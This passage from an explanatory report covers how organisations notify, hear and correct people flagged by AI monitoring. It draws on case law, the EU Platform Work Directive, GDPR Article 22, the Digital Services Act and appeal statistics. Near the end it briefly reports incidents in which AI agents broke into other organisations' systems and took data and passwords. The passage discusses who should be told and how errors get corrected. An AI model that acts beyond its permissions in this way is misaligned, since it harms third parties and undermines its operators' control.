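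AI monitoring can flag innocent family photographs. In 2022 The New York Times reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's AI flagged the pictures and Google reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account. Google's reviewers had looked at the pictures without noticing any redness or rash, so human review doesn't help much if the reviewer lacks the context.

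Judging a conversation is even harder than judging an image. An exact copy of an illegal image is also illegal, but a sentence that is a threat from one user can be a line in another user's screenplay, so a hash match between two messages would prove only that both users typed the same words.

The law partly reflects this difference. In *Brillhart* the judges relied on the fact that a person had viewed the same file before, and left open whether a search with no human involvement could count. So an officer who opens a file that only a classifier has flagged takes a legal risk, even in states where a match to a previously viewed file is enough. If an employee has viewed the file first, courts generally let the police view it too. Having someone read a conversation before the company reports it makes the report more accurate and easier for the police to use.

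### What a usable referral contains

Many of the problems in these cases arose because reports went to the wrong place or left out something the police needed. In *Lowers*, the report went to the wrong county and stayed there for almost six months. The police eventually searched the home of a couple with children aged 8 and 13, and found nothing illegal on ten devices. The suspect was their 21-year-old son, who had moved out. The report had correctly identified the home's internet connection, but that didn't show who had used it.

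A referral should separate what the company knows from what it infers, and include any evidence that the user may not be dangerous. It should leave out conversations unrelated to the danger. In this invented example, a user has told a chatbot that he will set fire to his former employer's shop.

| Part of the referral | Example |
|---|---|
| Recipient | The police force for the town where the shop is, by telephone and then in writing. |
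| What the user wrote | The full text of six messages, with dates, times and time zone, and the chatbot's replies. |
| How the company found it | A classifier flagged one message. It was not a match to known material. In testing, 4% of such flags led to a referral. |
| Who has read it | Two trained reviewers read the whole conversation. Nobody has opened the user's other 40 conversations. |
| Why it may be urgent | He named the shop, said that he would act on Friday and asked when the cleaner leaves. |
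| Reasons for doubt | He called an earlier message a joke. The company doesn't know whether he has ever been near the shop. |
| Who he may be | The name on the payment card, an email address and an internet address. Other people may use the same account or connection. |
| What the company has done | It has suspended the account and saved the records. |
| What it is asking for | An urgent check on the user and a warning to the shop. |
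| Contact | A named employee who can answer questions at any hour and give the police more records when the law allows. |
| Follow-up | A request to hear whether the threat was real, so that the company can measure how often its referrals are right. |

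## Notice, reply, appeal and correction

In most cases, a person flagged by an AI monitoring system can hear the accusation and answer it before anyone decides what to do. A few cases are too urgent for this. For example, a company that tells the police about a user's plan to burn down a shop usually can't warn the user first, because he might then act sooner.

The Cleveland schools dismissed James Loudermill, a security guard, in 1980 because he had written on his job application that he had never been convicted of a felony. He had been, but he said he had thought the conviction was for a lesser offence. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that before dismissing public employees who have a right to keep their jobs, an employer must tell them the charges, explain its evidence and let them give their side. A full hearing can come later. The employer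 had to ask Loudermill what he had believed about his conviction because the récord showed only the conviction itself.

### What a person needs in order to answer

The notice should tell an employee what she is accused of doing in enough detail for her to check it, not just that she "misused customer data". If it states that her account opened 212 customer files between 18:40 and 19:05 on 9 March, she can check where she was. She also needs to know which rule the employer thinks she broke, because that rule may not cover what she did. The evidence she receives should include anything in her favour, because the employer holds nearly all the records and she may not know what to ask for.

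The notice should explain what the monitor contributed. If the monitor only pointed a reviewer to a server log, the recipient needs the log. If the monitor's score is the evidence, the recipient needs a way to test it. Houston's school district used to rate teachers with a private company's software, which estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. The company kept its method secret, so the teachers couldn't check their scores. In 2017 a federal judge let their due process claim go ahead for that reason, and the district settled.

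A flagged employee should also know how often flags like hers are right, which is the monitor's precision, not its false positive rate. Guilty employees will quote this figure too, but it can't help them much if the reviewer has found corroborating evidence. If the reviewer hasn't, the figure ought to make the decision-maker hesitate.

The time to reply should run from when the person receives the notice. Michigan gave benefit claimants ten days to answer a questionnaire, but many probably never saw it. A week is reasonable for an ordinary workplace case, but the person should get longer if they need records from someone else. They must also be able to read the notice. Seattle's model notice for delivery workers who lose access to an app comes in English and 16 other languages, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Resources*.

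### What the organisation may withhold

The organisation should normally tell the employee what conduct was flagged, but may withhold how the monitor recognised it. If a company announces that its monitor flags anyone who opens more than 200 files in an hour, future thieves will stay below that limit. Telling an employee when her account opened the files gives her no new information if she is guilty, but if she is innocent, she may be learning of it for the first time. The organisation may also remove other people's data and, where there is a real risk of retaliation, a witness's name. If the employee might delete records, the organisation can copy them first and send the notice a day later, which is better than sending a vague notice.

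An organisation can summarise what it leaves out, provided the summary is specific enough to answer. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights considered the cases of terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained partly on secret evidence. Security-cleared lawyers called special advocates had seen the evidence, but the suspects had not. The court held that each suspect still had to know enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions.

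The same limit applies to an independent examiner who inspects a monitor's settings on an employee's behalf. The examiner can check whether the monitor applied its own rule correctly, but can't know that the employee lent her laptop to a colleague that evening.

Companies also claim that their methods are trade secrets. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the credit agency had actually applied, and that a complicated formula wouldn't be enough. If a company says this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. Employers would do well to copy this arrangement, because a company shouldn't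 judge its own claim to secrecy.

### A sample notice

In this invented example, the 400-person company writes to an employee the day after a flag.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| What we think happened | Between 18:40 and 19:05 on 9 March, your account opened 212 customer files belonging to another sales team. We don't know who was using the account. |
| The rule | Section 4 of the data policy: staff may open only the customer files they need for their work. |
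| The evidence | The server log, attached. It doesn't show that anyone copied the files. The door record, also attached, shows you leaving the building at 18:15. |
| The monitor's part | Software flagged the session, and an analyst then checked the server log. Nobody has made a finding. |
| How often such flags are right | In our last test, 30 of every 100 flags of this kind turned out to be misconduct. |
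| What we have left out | The settings that trigger a flag. An examiner from outside the company has seen them and found nothing in them that would help your case. |
| For now | A senior manager outside your team has suspended you on full pay until 24 March, to protect the files while we investigate. |
| Your reply | Please reply by 17 March, in writing or at a meeting. You may bring a colleague or a union representative, and you may ask for more time or for other records. We won't treat silence as an admission. |
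| Who decides | A named manager who took no part in the investigation or the suspension. The outcome could be anything from no action to dismissal. |
| Appeal | You can appeal within 10 working days of the decision to a director who hasn't worked on the case. If you succeed, we will correct your record and inform everyone we told. |

### Articles 10 and 11 of the Platform Work Directive

The European Union's directive makes some of this law for platform workers. Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract. The platform must employ enough people to oversee its systems, give them the training and authority to override a decision, and not punish them for doing so. At least every two years, it must evaluate how the systems' decisions affect workers, and involve the workers' representatives in the evaluation.

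Article 11 entitles a courier to an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and to a contact person who can discuss it. If the platform suspends her account or refuses to pay her, it must give her written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. She can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a precise, reasoned reply. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, if it can't, compensate her. It must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, including switching the system off if appropriate.

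The deadline for correcting a decision can fall before the deadline for replying to a request for review. If a platform suspends a courier on 1 March and she asks for a review on 12 March, the platform has until 26 March to reply. But Article 11 requires it to correct an infringement within two weeks of adopting the decision, which would be by 15 March. National laws could fix this by counting both periods from the request for review.

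A bigger gap is that the directive, like California's SB 947, doesn't require notice before the decision. The platform can send its reasons on the day it suspends the courier, so she may lose her income before anyone has heard her side. Seattle's ordinance for delivery workers generally requires 14 days' notice, except for alleged egregious misconduct. Uber and Instacart tried to block the ordinance and lost in a federal appeals court in March, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* (2026).

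In a court dispute under the directive, the judge can order the platform to disclose confidential evidence, with measures to protect it. Platforms may not retaliate against workers who complain, and a breach of Articles 7 to 11 can bring a fine of up to the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. But most countries have not yet written the directive into national law. Article 11 does not cover workers who count as business users under a 2019 regulation, which has its own rules on giving reasons and handling complaints. The European Commission has proposed repealing that regulation.

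### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives everyone, including warehouse staff and people who use chatbots, the right not to be subject to a decision that software alone makes and that has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

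Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so companies may try to avoid it by adding a person who approves everything. The EU's Court of Justice limited this tactic in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a flag might count as a decision if managers nearly always follow it.

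In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The part that postponed AI Act duties is already in force. The proposed Article 22 would replace people's right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with a list of cases in which companies may make them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The new text would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. A delivery company might then argue that it needs automated suspensions even though its staff could review each one.

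National governments first dropped this change from their draft, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. By June they had put part of it back. The draft in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) keeps Article 22 as a right, but its explanatory text still allows automation where a human could decide. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments agreed their position on 21 October and that negotiations can start once Parliament agrees its own. The existing Article 22 therefore still applied in early December 2026.

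The package could also make it harder to obtain evidence. The GDPR lets people ask a company for their personal data, and Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights at work. The Commission would let a company refuse a request if someone abuses the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A driver who requests her trip records to contest a suspension has such a purpose, so the company might well call her request abuse.

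The June draft would instead require evidence of an abusive intention, such as an offer to withdraw the request in return for a benefit. That is better, but its examples also include requests meant to "adversely affect a judicial procedure", which an employer facing a lawsuit could try to interpret broadly. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026, netzpolitik.org) reports that a study by the European Trade Union Institute concludes that the Commission's proposal weakens workers' data rights.

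### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users of online platforms two ways to contest a removed post or a closed account without going to court. The platform must first state its reasons, including the facts and the rule it relied on, and whether it used automation to find the content or make the decision. It doesn't have to give reasons for deceptive bulk advertising, where an explanation would mostly help spammers.

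Under Article 20, the user then has at least six months to complain to the platform for free. The platform may not use software alone to decide complaints, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. Under Article 21, the user can also take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The platform pays most of the cost even if it wins, unless the user acted in bad faith. The body normally has 90 days to decide, but its decision doesn't bind the platform.

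Both routes apply only to services that spread users' content to the public, and they exempt most small companies. Someone who loses an account over a private conversation with a chatbot may therefore be unable to use either.

### How often appeals succeed

The European Commission reported in 2026 that users had contested about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in roughly two years, and the platforms had reversed about 30% of them. It also reported that independent dispute bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

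One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, ruled against the platform in more than three quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions. It made some of those rulings because the platform hadn't supplied the content, so the figure doesn't show that platforms get three quarters of such cases wrong.

In 2021 Seattle became the first American city to let ride-hailing drivers challenge a *deactivation*, the loss of their account, before an arbitrator. The Drivers Union ran a centre that represented them. *Deactivation with and without Representation* covers about 1,400 deactivation cases from July 2021 to January 2023, a survey of 134 drivers and focus groups with 16. About 80% of the drivers the centre helped got their accounts back, according to The Columbian's *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations*. But the median suspension for drivers who succeeded was 111 days, in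 which a driver who normally clears $800 a week would have lost about $12,700.

The 80% figure applies to drivers who had help. In its 2021 report on the centre, the Drivers Union argued that rights have little effect unless drivers get support in using them. The union has an interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion is plausible for drivers who speak limited English and have to deal with a company, an insurer and a licensing office at once.

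Washington State has since replaced the city's scheme for ride-hailing drivers with its own. It covers deactivations of three days or more, and companies must tell drivers that they may have a right to appeal and to representation. But under the state's agreement with Uber, drivers can't appeal if the company deactivated them for assault, harassment, discrimination, fraud or driving under the influence, according to GeekWire's *Uber inks first-in-the-nation deal with Washington state for driver appeal process*. Uber has good reason to keep a driver off the road while it investigates an accusation of assault, but much less reason to refuse an appeal, since these accusations do the most harm when they are false. Refusing appeals is especially hard to justify in fraud cases, because the suspicion often comes from software.

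The figures are higher still in New York, where the Independent Drivers Guild, which represents drivers, said it had won reinstatement for more than 4,000 drivers in a year, or 90% of the cases it opened, according to Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers*. Uber couldn't confirm the number. The guild also said that many drivers had lost their accounts over late vehicle inspections or missing licence documents and got them back once they had fixed the problem. In those cases, both the deactivation and the reinstatement may have been correct.

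### Why a reversal rate isn't an error rate

Only some people appeal, and they are rarely typical of everyone who could. Suppose two companies each suspend 10,000 people, and their appeal panels always decide correctly.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suspensions | 500 (5%) | 4,000 (40%) |
| Appeals from people it wrongly suspended | 250 | 200 |
| Appeals from people it rightly suspended | 190 | 180 |
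| Share of appeals that succeed | 57% | 53% |

Company B makes eight times as many mistakes as Company A, but its reversal rate is slightly lower. Half of the workers wrongly suspended by Company A appealed, compared with one in 20 at Company B, perhaps because B's notices are vague or its workers don't expect to win.

Dividing successful appeals by all suspensions gives 2.5% for A and 2% for B. These are minimum error rates, because the panels never see the mistakes that nobody appeals. The calculation also requires the total number of suspensions, which companies often don't disclose. Seattle requires delivery apps to give its Office of Labor Standards data on deactivations, challenges and reinstatements.

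To estimate its real error rate, a company has to look at cases that nobody appealed. It could pick 400 at random and give them to reviewers who don't know the original outcome. If 60 turn out to be wrong, the error rate among unappealed cases is about 15%, give or take 3.5 percentage points. The company should correct those 60 as well.

### Putting a mistake right

Someone who wins an appeal should get back her job or account, along with any pay she lost. Her file should show that the flag was wrong, or the next manager may count it as an earlier incident. If she can't or doesn't want to return, the organisation should pay her more than the lost wages. People sometimes have good reasons not to go back. Diallo, for example, found his colleagues distant when he returned.

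The organisation also has to correct what it told others. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, a company that corrects or erases personal data must normally inform everyone to whom it disclosed the data. It can't delete a report from police files, but it can write to the same contact, quote the reference number and explain what was wrong. The organisation should also act on corrections it receives from others. Google should have restored the San Francisco father's account once the police had cleared him.

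An error in one case may have affected others. Suppose the insurance company finds that the update which stopped its monitoring software produced false gaps for nine handlers, two of whom had already accepted written warnings. Neither appealed, because they could not have known about the fault. The company should withdraw both warnings without waiting for a complaint, unless other evidence supports them.

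If a faulty monitor has affected many decisions, the company should list every decision that relied on the faulty version, stop any continuing harm, such as deductions from wages, and then decide each case again without the flag. If the method was unsound, checking cases one by one before correcting any prolongs the harm. In 2020 Australia's government announced that it would refund about 470,000 Robodebt debts, worth A$721 million, because it had calculated them wholly or partly by averaging people's income. People didn't have to prove that their own debt was wrong.

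Some of them may have owed money, but the government had no sound evidence of which ones. It could still investigate anyone against whom it had better evidence than an average.

### When the finding is about an AI system

An AI agent doesn't need notice, but a finding about an agent can easily become a finding about a person. In the password-file example, the reviewer concluded that the main cause was an instruction the engineer had failed to write. The engineer should see the transcript and the reruns, and be able to reply, before anyone mentions the finding in her performance review.

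When a provider stops a customer's agent, the customer should be able to contest the decision, because they may know that the agent had permission. If an outside tester blames the model, its developer should be able to point out mistakes, such as a misconfigured test, but not veto the finding. Other customers who use the same version need to hear about a confirmed fault, since their agents may have it too.

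Third parties are the easiest to overlook. An organisation may not notice that an agent has broken into its systems, as Anthropic's incidents showed. It needs to know which systems the agent entered and when, what data and passwords were taken, and whom to call. It should also be able to dispute the finding, because its server logs may contain evidence of damage that is missing from the operator's transcripts.

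An operator's lawyers may advise silence, since an admission could lead to a lawsuit. But until the operator tells the victim, the victim won't know to change its passwords or warn its customers. Under the GDPR, an organisation generally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify its regulator, so the operator's delay also delays notice to the regulator. The governments' June draft of the Digital Omnibus would extend this to 96 hours and require notification only when the risk to people is high.

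If the operator later changes its explanation, as Anthropic did in September, it should send the new one to everyone who received the old one, because they may have relied on the old explanation when deciding to keep using the model.

### Signs that an appeal route doesn't work

- People have to appeal to find out what they did wrong.
- The form is inside the account that the company has locked.
- The same manager, team or software decides the appeal, or the reply repeats the original notice.
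- The most serious accusations are exempt.
- A temporary suspension usually ends before anyone decides the appeal.
- Hardly anyone appeals, or speakers of one language appeal far less often than their colleagues.
- People with a union or a journalist behind them nearly always win, and people on their own nearly always lose.
- Successful appellants get their accounts back but not their lost pay, and nobody corrects the reports that the company sent to others.
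- The same kind of flag keeps failing on appeal, and nobody changes the monitor.
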